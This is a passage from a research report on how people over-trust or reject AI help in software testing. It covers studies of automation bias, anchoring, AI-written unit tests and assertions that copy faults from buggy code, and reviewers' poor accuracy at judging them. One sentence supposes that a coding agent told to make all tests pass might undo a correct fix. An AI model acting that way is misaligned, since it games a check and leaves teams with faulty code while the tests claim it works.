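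The comparison of 59% and 97% is especially useful because both groups could see the same gauges. The computer gave its users extra information, but they used it instead of the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load.

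The students had no stake in a real flight, and both experiments required constant attention, whereas a tester can usually pause. But a tester who supervises a coding agent often does something else while it works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described watching videos while a coding agent worked. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

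The same researchers then asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, even when they felt highly confident.

Many of those who missed a defect had done some checking, so inattention only partly explains why they missed it. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In the inequality, a general check like this, such as ten minutes spent on shop orders of 50, 150 and 200, uses the full checking time but has no chance of finding the error.

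### Anchoring and lost exploration in engineering design

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one sees. It can lead people to accept wrong advice even if they are willing to put in effort, because the advice influences which alternatives they think of.

Engineers accepted wrong advice long before AI could give it. In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked designers to solve problems such as making a spill-proof coffee cup, and first showed some of them an example solution. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both. Designers who had seen it were more likely to include these forbidden features in their own designs.

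In *A Cautionary Tale About the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams*, Zhang, Raina, Cagan and McComb (2021) gave some engineering design teams an actual deep-learning system that suggested changes to their designs. Partway through, they abruptly changed the problem. The AI improved only the weaker teams' early results, and it made the stronger teams' results worse both before and after the change.

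This could be because teams that adopt the system's proposals try fewer of their own ideas. A strong team loses more this way than a weak team, because its own ideas would have been better on average than the proposals. But strong teams may also have lost time reading and discussing proposals they did not need, and the teams' final results are consistent with both explanations.

The result differs from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI combinations did best when the person was stronger than the AI. In most of those experiments, people chose between fixed options in separate cases. In design, each step builds on the one before, so a poor suggestion accepted early can affect everything that follows.

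In the quiz-style experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. One strong team rejected too much correct advice, and one weak team accepted too much wrong advice. Teams of middling skill had the best balance between accepting and rejecting advice. Managers therefore can't assume that the best engineers will also be the best at handling AI suggestions.

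In software testing, anchoring may affect which tests an engineer thinks of. If an AI system proposes orders of 50 and 150, the engineer may add similar ones, such as 60 and 200. An engineer working without suggestions might have tested an order of exactly 100. Jansson and Smith's result makes this plausible, although designing a cup differs from choosing test inputs.

### Trust, self-confidence and fluent output

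People have less reason to check a system's advice when they trust the system more, or to overrule it when they doubt themselves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office work at least weekly. Participants described 936 tasks and reported whether they had thought critically about each and how much effort it took.

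Participants who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their effort had shifted from finding information and producing material to verifying and combining what the AI produced.

The survey did not test whether anyone had accepted wrong advice. If people are more confident in AI on tasks it does well, thinking less about those tasks could be sensible reliance. People may also have reported their own behaviour inaccurately.

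*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem. In the experiment, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. Participants who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, barely more than the 47.9 for those who said they used it sometimes.

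Pearson and colleagues also tested whether people defer to AI in particular. They told some participants that the guidance came from an AI system and others that it came from people. On average, participants followed wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces when they thought it came from AI and on 16.7 when they thought it came from people. Overall, the source made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the guidance. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

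Among participants given AI guidance, those with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The researchers found no such link among participants given human guidance. This is a correlation, and the guidance in the study was wrong half the time, which is much worse than most engineers would tolerate.

People may also trust language models because of how they write. Pearson and colleagues point out that people listen for pauses and rephrasing to judge how sure a speaker is, and AI output often lacks these cues. A wrong expected price can look as tidy as a right one. Showing the AI's reasoning does not necessarily help. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people tended to rely too much on the AI's verdict when it was shown with its reasoning or confidence. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the evidence were no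 less accurate than people without help.

### Biases in programmers' work

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each. Participants could use any language model and described their thoughts aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, of which 808 involved a language model.

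They counted an action as biased if two researchers agreed that it fitted at least one of 15 categories of bias, based on what the developer did and said. By this measure, 56.4% of the actions with a language model were biased. The counts in the paper imply a figure of 43.7% for the other actions. (The paper's abstract describes 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a language model, but that share is actually 46.4%.)

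The most common category, with 156 of the 808 actions, was a preference for instant results over long-term quality. One developer pasted in ChatGPT's code for a page's appearance without knowing whether it would work, and it broke the page. The second most common category, with 102 actions, was a preference for suggestions from an automated source, which includes automation bias. Another developer, who did not want to deal with HTML, copied a complete program from ChatGPT without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with a second AI tool, and took seven minutes to get a version that ran without errors.

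An action labeled "biased" was not necessarily wrong, since one of the categories is treating the AI as human, which could include thanking it. The researchers also recorded which actions developers later undid or discarded, a rough sign of a mistake. Among actions involving a language model, developers reversed 29.8% of the biased ones and 29.5% overall, so biased actions were almost no more likely to be reversed than the average action.

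One category, fixation on an early assumption, did predict reversals. Developers reversed 43.4% of the actions in this category. One developer, for example, blamed the programming environment for an error and kept copying the same code into new cells until she realised that the file path was wrong.

The rate of bias may have been higher with language models because developers used them for harder work. The researchers also knew which actions involved a model when they assigned the labels, which may have influenced their judgment. An older list of biases from before language models gave similar figures, 53.7% with a model and 42.7% without, so the choice of categories does not fully explain the difference. Because the study had only 14 developers, its detailed examples are more useful than its percentages.

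### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It often appears after people see the algorithm make an error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

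The developers in Zhou's study sometimes reacted the same way. After ChatGPT gave one of them a faulty answer to a debugging question, he dismissed its later, correct answer, saying, "It seems like it's just providing the same thing again." Another developer stopped using language models for all debugging after a model failed to fix one bug. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), one participant stopped using an automatic fact-checking tool for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong, although by the researchers' count it got 44 of 45 verdicts right.

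That participant could not see the tool's full record, and an error on the first use is evidence that a tool may be poor. Giving up after one error is harder to justify for someone who has already seen many correct answers, or who assumes that a tool that fails at one kind of task will fail at all the others.

False alarms can have a similar effect without any single memorable error. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding task with an alarm that was genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. When only a quarter were genuine, they ignored most alarms, including some genuine ones.

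Ignoring alarms in proportion to how often they are false is often a poor strategy, because the ignored alarms may be as likely to be real as the others. If every alarm is equally likely to be real, it makes sense to investigate all of them or none, whichever takes less time overall. Suppose a failed test takes 0.2 hours to investigate, a missed defect takes up 10 hours, and an investigation always shows whether the failure is real. Investigating then saves time if more than 2% of the failures are real. A tester who ignores three quarters of the failures because only a quarter are real would miss many defects that were worth finding. But if only 1% are real and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, it makes sense to ignore all the failures, and the team needs to fix the tests.

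## Writing tests with AI: more tests, more defects found, more false alarms

A tester using an AI system can produce several tests in the time it takes to write one by hand. More tests can find more defects, but they can also raise more false alarms. In the main experiment on this trade-off, students who used language models found more defects than students who didn't, because they wrote more tests.

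### The 2025 unit-testing experiment

In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave master's students 60 minutes to find as many defects as they could in a Java library by writing unit tests, each of which checks one small part of a program. The library had about 2,800 lines of code for lists and similar data structures, with 37 deliberately inserted faults. Students received the documentation and a compiled version they could run, but not the source code. They could use any AI tool. Of the 31 who shared their data, 30 used one, usually ChatGPT (versions 3.5 to 4o) or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

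The comparison group came from *Random Test Case Generation and Manual Unit Testing* (Ramler, Winkler and Schmidt, 2012), in which 48 master's students tested the same library by hand, also for 60 minutes.

For the 2025 group, the researchers first ran all the tests on a correct version of the library and set aside any that failed as false alarms. They then ran the remaining tests on 37 versions with one fault each, and counted a fault as found if at least one test failed. This measures what the tests could detect, whether or not the student understood the failure.

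| Average per student | By hand (2012) | With language models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 27.1 | 59.3 |
| Branch coverage | 16% | 26% |
| Defects found | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| False alarms | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Defects found per test | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| False alarms per 100 tests | 10.0 | 8.6 |

The last two rows are calculated from the totals, which were 1,780 tests and 153 false alarms with language models, and 1,301 tests and 130 false alarms by hand.

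Branch coverage is the share of a program's possible decision outcomes that the tests exercise. The shop's faulty condition, "greater than 100", has two outcomes, discount or no discount. Orders of 50 and 150 cover both but miss the defect, so high coverage does not guarantee that tests find faults. Tests with low coverage will also miss any faults in the code they never run.

Together, the students with language models found 33 different defects, compared with 24 for those who worked by hand. The best student found 22 with a model and nine by hand. Three apparent false alarms exposed a real defect that the researchers had not known about in the version that was supposed to be correct.

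### More tests, but not better ones

Students wrote 2.2 times as many tests each, but the number of defects found per test fell by about a fifth, so the number of defects found per student rose by a factor of almost 1.8. The entire increase came from the larger number of tests. If each test had found as many defects as in 2012, the students would have found about eight each instead of 6.5.

The first tests of a library tend to find the easy defects, so later tests find fewer, whoever writes them. The lower yield therefore doesn't show that the tests were worse. Students found about as many defects per percentage point of coverage with language models (0.25) as by hand (0.23). The models seem to have helped mostly by letting students cover more of the library within the hour.

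Long before language models, tools could find defects simply by generating many tests. Winkler, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Unfamiliar Code with Unit-Tests*, ran Randoop, a program that generates tests at random, on the same library. After two hours of setup, it generated 5,368 tests in two minutes. These tests found nine defects, as many as the best student found by hand, but not the same ones that students tended to find.

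Ramler and his co-authors attribute the additional false alarms to the larger number of tests, and found no sign that language models had any further effect. The totals support this, since there were slightly fewer false alarms per test with models, a difference small enough to be chance. But students who wrote more tests count for more in the totals, and one student wrote 321 of the 1,780 tests.

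The medians look less favourable. The median number of tests roughly doubled with AI, from 21.5 to 46.5, but the median number of false alarms more than tripled, from 1 to 3.5. A third of the students who worked by hand produced no false alarms, compared with a tenth of those with AI. A typical student's tests may therefore have been somewhat less reliable with AI, even though the overall rate of false alarms was no higher.

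A team would probably accept this trade-off. At the earlier figures of 0.2 hours per failed test and 10 hours per missed defect, the 2.4 extra false alarms take about half an hour, and the 2.8 extra defects found save 28 hours. That could change if testers started to ignore failed tests because so many were false alarms.

### How far to trust the comparison

No group in 2025 tested the library by hand, so the comparison is with students from 13 years earlier. The later students may have had better programming tools, different teaching or more experience, since most of them worked part-time in software or a related field. But experience is a less likely explanation, because when the researchers repeated the original study with professional developers in 2013, the results did not differ significantly from the students'.

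The rise in the number of tests is hard to explain without AI. The student who submitted 321 tests averaged one every 11 seconds over the hour, faster than anyone could type them. It is less certain that AI caused the rise in defects found, because a better-prepared class might also have found more than 3.7 defects per student by hand.

Students could also withhold their results, and those who did badly had more reason to. Three of the 34 participants withdrew. Even if all three had used AI and found nothing, the average would have been 5.9 defects, still well above 3.7. But the exercise was voluntary and earned extra course points, so weaker students may have skipped it.

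The two studies also count the faults differently. The 2012 study reports 35 seeded faults, while the 2025 study reports 37 plus the newly discovered one. If the earlier group had fewer faults to find, its average of 3.7 was 10.6% of the total, compared with 17.1% for the later group, which would make the gain slightly smaller.

The task suited language models because the library resembles the standard Java collections, of which the models had probably seen many examples in training. This resemblance can also mislead. One student submitted 31 tests that ran none of the library's code because they tested similar classes in standard Java instead. Those tests could not have found any of the faults, so this student must have been the one in the AI group who found none.

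The students had no source code to give the AI, so it could not copy expected results from the faulty lines. A team whose coding agent reads the code it is testing does not have this protection.

### Earlier test generators raised coverage but not fault detection

Before language models, researchers tried to help testers with programs that generate tests by analysing code. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 people, nearly all of them students; the first experiment had already been published in 2013. Participants had an hour to test a Java class (a self-contained unit of code) with five deliberately inserted faults, either by hand or with the generator EvoSuite. In the second experiment, each participant tested one class by hand and one with EvoSuite.

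EvoSuite searches for inputs that cover as many branches as possible. It has no specification, so it uses the code's current output as the expected result in each test. If a fault in the code makes that output wrong, the tester has to correct the expected result.

The second experiment gave these averages for the four classes:

| Class | Branch coverage by hand | With EvoSuite | Faults found by hand | With EvoSuite |
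|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 19% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| DocType | 27% | 81% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ArrayIntList | 50% | 79% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Rational | 82% | 83% | 1.17 | 1.92 |

With EvoSuite, participants found slightly fewer faults in Option and DocType, where coverage rose most, and more in Rational, where coverage hardly changed. None of the differences in faults found was statistically significant, but with only 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

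The first experiment suggests that the extra coverage did not help because participants left many wrong expected results in the generated tests. The tests that EvoSuite generated for Option could have exposed three of the five faults on average if participants had corrected those results. Participants with EvoSuite found only 0.38 faults, compared with 0.89 for those who worked by hand. Some of the uncorrected results were in fault-enforcing tests, which pass on faulty code and fail once someone corrects the fault.

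Participants who tested Rational with EvoSuite also spent the first 20 to 30 minutes understanding the generated tests, at roughly three minutes per test. Participants were also reluctant to discard bad tests. In the first experiment, a configuration mistake led EvoSuite to generate tests for DocType that expected an error which never occurred in normal use. No participant pointed this out, and most kept working from these tests instead of starting again.

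The students with language models had an average of about one minute per test, including the time to write prompts, run the tests and fix mistakes. Tests from a language model may be easier to read than EvoSuite's, but at that pace the students probably did not examine most of them closely.

People who used language models still found more defects, most likely because of where the expected results came from. EvoSuite took them from faulty code, while the language models could use documentation and general knowledge of how such a library should behave. Lack of coverage can't explain the difference, because people who tested Option by hand also left most of it untested, and quadrupling their coverage did not help. But the experiments used different code, faults and participants, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

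*Human-based Test Design versus Automated Test Generation* (Kurmaku, Enoiu and Kumrija, 2022) reviewed 21 papers that compared the older generators with manual testing and found a similar pattern. Generated tests usually took less time and achieved more coverage, but 14 papers reported that manual tests were better at finding faults, and two reported the opposite.

This count doesn't reflect the size or quality of the studies, and two of the 21 papers are the 2012 library study and the EvoSuite study. The reviewers could combine statistics from only four papers, and they called their comparison of manual and automatic testing inconclusive. They searched for papers in March 2020, before testers used language models, so their results are about an older kind of tool.

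### AI as a source of test ideas

An AI system can also suggest what to test and leave the tester to write the tests. This could be useful in exploratory testing, where a tester designs and runs tests at the same time and uses each result to decide what to try next. Tired testers tend to repeat obvious checks. When testing a one-time password, for example, they enter it before and after it expires but may not think to set the device's clock back.

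In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating the Impact of a Multi-Agent AI Assistant on Human Creativity*, Cai (2026) studied WICKED, a chatbot that gives this kind of help. One of its two modes challenges the tester's assumptions, and the other offers comparable cases from other fields. Ten people, most with no experience of exploratory testing, spent 15 minutes writing tests for a working to-do list and 15 minutes writing tests for a working shopping cart. They had the chatbot for only one of the two. Cai then put four faults into each program and carried out the tests to see which faults they exposed.

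The chatbot did not increase the number of tests. Six people wrote fewer with it, two wrote more and two wrote the same number. Its replies were slow, and some of its suggestions were too ambitious for 15 minutes. One participant, who had written eight tests unaided, wrote three with the chatbot and noted having no time to try one of its ideas.

In total, participants found 14 faults with the chatbot and 11 without. This comparison is misleading, because seven of the ten had the chatbot for the shopping cart, where people found more faults. The averages for each program separate the two effects:

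| Program | Faults found unaided | Faults found with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | 1.0 (7 people) | 0.7 (3 people) |
| Shopping cart | 1.3 (3 people) | 1.7 (7 people) |

The chatbot may have helped with the more complex program and not with the simple one, but one unusually good tester could have produced the difference between the groups on either program. The clearest result concerns a race condition in the shopping cart, a fault that appears only when two users act at nearly the same moment. Five of the seven people with the chatbot wrote a test that exposed it, and none of the three without the chatbot did. If the chatbot had no effect, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that all five people who exposed the fault had the chatbot.

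Cai also had a language model score the tests for novelty. Seven people scored higher with the chatbot, but six of them had used it on the shopping cart, which allows more unusual tests, so we can't tell from the scores whether the chatbot made anyone more creative.

### Professional testers and newer models

Two 2026 studies tested professionals, but both come from a technology services company that sells testing work and training, which gives it an interest in the results. In April, Sii (2026) reported on ten two-person teams that spent eight hours writing automated tests for an online shop. The five teams with AI delivered 5, 9, 37, 60 and 196 tests. Four of the teams without AI delivered five tests each, and the fifth delivered eight.

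Sii's own engineers also rated the work from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The teams with AI averaged 3.5 and the others 3.0, although a team without AI got the highest score, 4.3. Both groups scored lowest on the quality of their assertions, averaging 2.8 with AI and 2.0 without. Sii matched the teams by skill but does not report assigning them at random, and the best teams with AI included particularly experienced engineers. The study did not measure how many defects the tests found.

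The company's second study did. For Sii's *AI Is Not Enough*, 16 teams used AI to test a loan application system with 19 seeded faults. There was no group without AI, so the study can't show whether AI improved fault detection. It does show how loosely the number of tests and the number of faults found can be related when everyone has AI:

| Tests written | Seeded faults found |
|---|---|
| 60 | 8 |
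| 196 | 1 |
| 263 | 8 |
| 912 | 10 |

These are four of the 16 results. Across all 16, the correlation between the number of tests and the number of faults found is 0.40, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Without the team that wrote 912 tests, it drops to 0.06. That team found the most faults, so writing more tests may still have helped, but it wrote 91 tests for each fault it found, compared with 7.5 for the team that wrote 60 tests.

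On average, the professional teams found about one seeded fault for every 31 tests, compared with one for every nine among the students in the library experiment. Harder faults could explain much of this difference. Sii also counted only faults that teams described in a bug report, while Ramler and his co-authors counted any fault that made a test fail.

Thirteen of the 16 teams reported a wrong status code, which is visible in a single response. Only two teams noticed that a user's old session stayed active after a password change. No team reported the race condition when two analysts decided on the same loan application, or noticed that the system let analysts approve applicants with a negative credit score.

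Some teams had identified the right risks. According to Sii, the best-performing team's risk register included several of the faults that the team missed, and the team had written tests for those areas. The tests passed anyway because none of their assertions checked for the violation itself.

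## Checking the expected results that AI writes

A language model that writes a test may take the expected result from the code being tested, as EvoSuite does, so a fault in the code can end up in the test. The test then passes, and a reviewer has to notice the mistake without a test failure to warn them.

### Where an expected result comes from

Suppose an AI system copies an expected price of 100 from the shop's faulty code into a test, and the team merges the test because it passes. Months later a customer complains, and a programmer corrects the discount condition. The test now fails even though the code is right. The programmer has to find out which of the two is wrong, and someone in a hurry, or an agent told to make all tests pass, might undo the correction.

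Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and classified test oracles by their source of authority, meaning whatever a tester would cite to defend a verdict. If the specification gives a price of 90 but the code returns 100, a tester would cite the specification to defend an expected price of 90 and the code to defend 100. An oracle based on the code can detect later changes in behaviour, but not a fault that is already there. In just over half of the studies, the oracle didn't rely on a specification. The finished test doesn't show where the expected result came from, since a line that expects 100 looks the same whether the figure came from the code, an earlier version of the program or the model's general knowledge of shops.

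Taking expected results from the code is useful for regression testing, which means rerunning tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The program's current output is a quick source of expected results, and using it works as long as that output is right.

### How faulty code affects AI-written tests

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often faults get into tests. They took 318 Java methods (named blocks of code that do one job) with real bugs from open-source projects, and had 11 language models write tests for them. The models saw different information each time:

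| What the model saw | Tests that assert the fault | Tests that expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| No code for the method, only its name and context | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| A description that the model wrote from the faulty code | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The remaining tests gave the same result on the faulty version and the corrected one. One method should have reported two pieces of text as equal whenever they had the same characters. The faulty version reported that "abc" differed from "abc" if the program stored the two in different kinds of object. A model that read this code wrote a test asserting that they differed.

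The third row is the most useful comparison, because nobody has the corrected code while a fault is still undiscovered. Showing a model the faulty code more than doubled the share of tests that asserted the faulty behaviour, but hardly changed the share that exposed the fault. The models exposed faults in an average of 55 methods without seeing the method's code, and in 45 when they could see it.

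Better models may not solve this. The models that wrote the most tests exposing faults when given corrected code also tended to write the most tests asserting faulty behavior as correct when given faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better are more easily misled by its faults. They tested models from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the newest ones.

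Coding agents often write a program and its tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, imitated this with five language models on short Python tasks. They kept only faulty programs and asked the model that wrote each one for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because, for each task, the researchers chose the faulty program that was hardest to catch.

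Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests from the code alone, and 13.2 points fewer than tests from the description alone. The difference did not come from coverage or the number of tests. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program give a wrong output. Tests from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the other tests but detected more, which suggests that the other tests often triggered faults but contained the wrong expected result.

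*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) also found that expected results written from requirements agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

The expected results that models write do not always copy the code's behaviour. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) removed the assertions from tests that exposed real bugs and asked two older models to write new ones. When the models were given the whole faulty class, their assertions both exposed the bug and passed on the corrected code in about 54% of cases.

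Names in the code may help a model guess what the programmer intended. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether assertions were correct. When they replaced meaningful test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. They concluded that people need to inspect every expected result a model suggests.

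### How well programmers judge assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could check expected results written by AI. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result. Language models had written the assertions, and the researchers balanced correct and incorrect ones. Participants could assume that the functions were right. They decided whether each assertion was correct, meaning it would never fail on a right result, and rated their confidence.

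Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their answer was right. The researchers found no sign that people with more experience of programming, Python, assertions or language models were more accurate.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. With the variables renamed, the incorrect assertion was:

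```
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion goes through list a and keeps the numbers that are also in b. Its last condition counts how often a number appears in the result, not in a, so it doesn't rule out duplicates, although it seems to. If a is [1, 1, 2] and b is [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and fails. Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

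These two percentages probably come from 10 to 20 people each, and other functions gave very different results. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% of participants identified the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one. The averages therefore depend on which functions and assertions the researchers chose.

The correct assertions were not always thorough. For example, the assertion for the two lists checks that every number in the result is in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. Participants rated how completely each assertion described the function. Their ratings for correct assertions rose slightly with the number of bugs the assertion could detect, but the correlation of 0.18 is too weak for a reviewer to rely on.

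The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to hold because they measured people's understanding, not the models' ability. This is reasonable if the mistakes newer models still make are about as hard to spot as those in the study, which nobody has tested.

A more important difference is that the code in the experiment was correct, so a programmer who doubted the assertion about the two lists could run it with a repeated number and see it fail. The shop's test for an order of 100 passes until someone corrects the code, so running it doesn't show the reviewer that anything is wrong.

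People had similar trouble before language models. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students to judge conditions generated for three Java classes by Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and looks for patterns. The students misjudged an average of 9% to 32% of the correct conditions and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group of students. This makes it less likely that trust in AI fully explains the later result. To reject a condition, a person has to think of a case that breaks it, and if they can't, they will tend to accept it.

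### Explanations and ways of checking

Kaufman and her co-authors originally set out to study comments, the short explanations that language models often write next to code. Each assertion came with one of these:

- a comment that matched it exactly
- a comment that was stricter than the assertion
- a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked
- a comment that both added and left out conditions
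- no comment

Contrary to the researchers' prediction that comments would help, people were no more accurate overall with a comment than without one, even when the comment matched the assertion exactly. They also took longer, averaging 115 seconds with an exact comment and 94 seconds with none.

Comments that left something out did the most harm. People were less accurate with them than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037) and more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99, p = 0.005). Accuracy was also lower with these comments than with none (54.3% compared with 62.7%), but the researchers do not report a statistical test of that difference. The evidence for lower accuracy is weaker than the evidence for higher confidence, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

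In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped when they made errors quick to spot, such as a path that crossed a wall. A comment that restates an assertion in English does not make errors quick to spot. Even with an exact comment on the assertion about the two lists, the reader would still have to think of a list with a repeated number.

In a second study, ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each, all with exact comments. They gave 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones. The researchers identified five ways of checking:

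- comparing each part of the assertion with the function
- following the data through the assertion step by step
- trying an example that should pass
- looking for an example that fails
- going by intuition

Programmers did well when they could compare an assertion with the requirements part by part. For example, one noticed that an assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. This comparison is less useful when the assertion seems to include every requirement but contains a mistake in one, as in the assertion about the two lists.

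Participants relied at least partly on intuition for 12 answers, and seven of those were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. One participant who accepted an assertion said, "I can't think of how I'm not right." People may have relied on intuition when an assertion was hard, so the difference does not prove that intuition caused the mistakes.

Participants used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 the example confirmed a doubt they already had. Those who had no initial doubt often did not look for a failing example. In the main experiment, participants who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who identified it as incorrect took 123.

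### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer who accepts every assertion will be right about all the correct ones and miss all the incorrect ones, even if they can't tell the difference. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a reviewer distinguishes correct assertions from incorrect ones and how much they lean toward accepting or rejecting. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

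The theory assumes that each assertion gives the reviewer an impression of how right it looks. Correct assertions look more right on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer accepts whatever looks right enough. Let H be the share of correct assertions that people accept and F the share of incorrect assertions that they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Then:

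sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell the two kinds apart. A c of 0 means no lean either way, and here a negative c means a lean towards accepting. In the experiment, H was 0.739 and F was 1 − 0.490, or 0.510:

d′ = 0.640 − 0.025 ≈ 0.62

c = −(0.640 + 0.025) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.33

Participants were therefore poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and also leaned towards accepting both. The low sensitivity (d′) is the bigger problem. With the same d′ and no lean towards accepting, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly, which is 13 percentage points higher for incorrect assertions but 12 points lower for correct ones.

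Telling reviewers to be more suspicious makes them reject more correct assertions as well as more incorrect ones. If their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the two, is 0.62, they would have to reject about 59% of the correct assertions to catch 80% of the incorrect ones. They can catch more incorrect assertions and reject fewer correct ones only if they get better evidence, for example by running the assertion on unusual inputs.

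Sensitivity varies with the task. Calculated from the averages that Staats and colleagues report, d′ ranges from about 0.4 to 1.5, depending on the class and the group of students. These values are approximate because group averages tend to understate how well a typical person can tell correct expected results from incorrect ones.

### What a review achieves

Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, which is far more than most teams would accept from an AI system. Suppose instead that an AI system writes 1,000 assertions, of which 10% are wrong, and that reviewers judge them as accurately as the participants did:

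| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct assertions | 665 | 235 |
| 100 wrong assertions | 51 | 49 |

Reviewers accept 716 assertions, of which 51 are wrong, so the review cuts the error rate from 10% to about 7%. They also reject 26% of the correct assertions, almost five for each wrong one they reject. If only 2% of the assertions were wrong before review, reviewers would reject about 26 correct assertions for each wrong one.

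Such a review could still be worthwhile. At the speeds in the experiment, it would take about 29 hours, or 36 minutes for each wrong assertion removed. That is much less than the 10 hours of later work that this report assumes each missed error causes. Reviewers would also need to replace or reconsider the 235 correct assertions they had rejected, which would add 47 hours at 12 minutes each. In total, the work would take 76 hours and save 490.

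People are probably less accurate when errors are rare, because they have less reason to spend time checking. The calculation doesn't account for this. If reviewers had the same d′ but accepted 95% of the correct assertions, they would also accept about 85% of the wrong ones. They would reject only 45 correct assertions, but about 9% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong, so the review would achieve very little.

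### Tests that keep faults in place

A fault-enforcing test, such as the shop's test that expects 100, can cause trouble long after someone merges it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens if nobody checks for such tests. They used 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries:

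1. They made small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition, to create 60,780 altered versions. This technique comes from mutation testing, which teams can also use to check how good their tests are.
2. They kept the versions that passed the project's own tests but that a language model, shown both versions, could expose with a new test. Each of these had a detectable fault that the project's tests missed.
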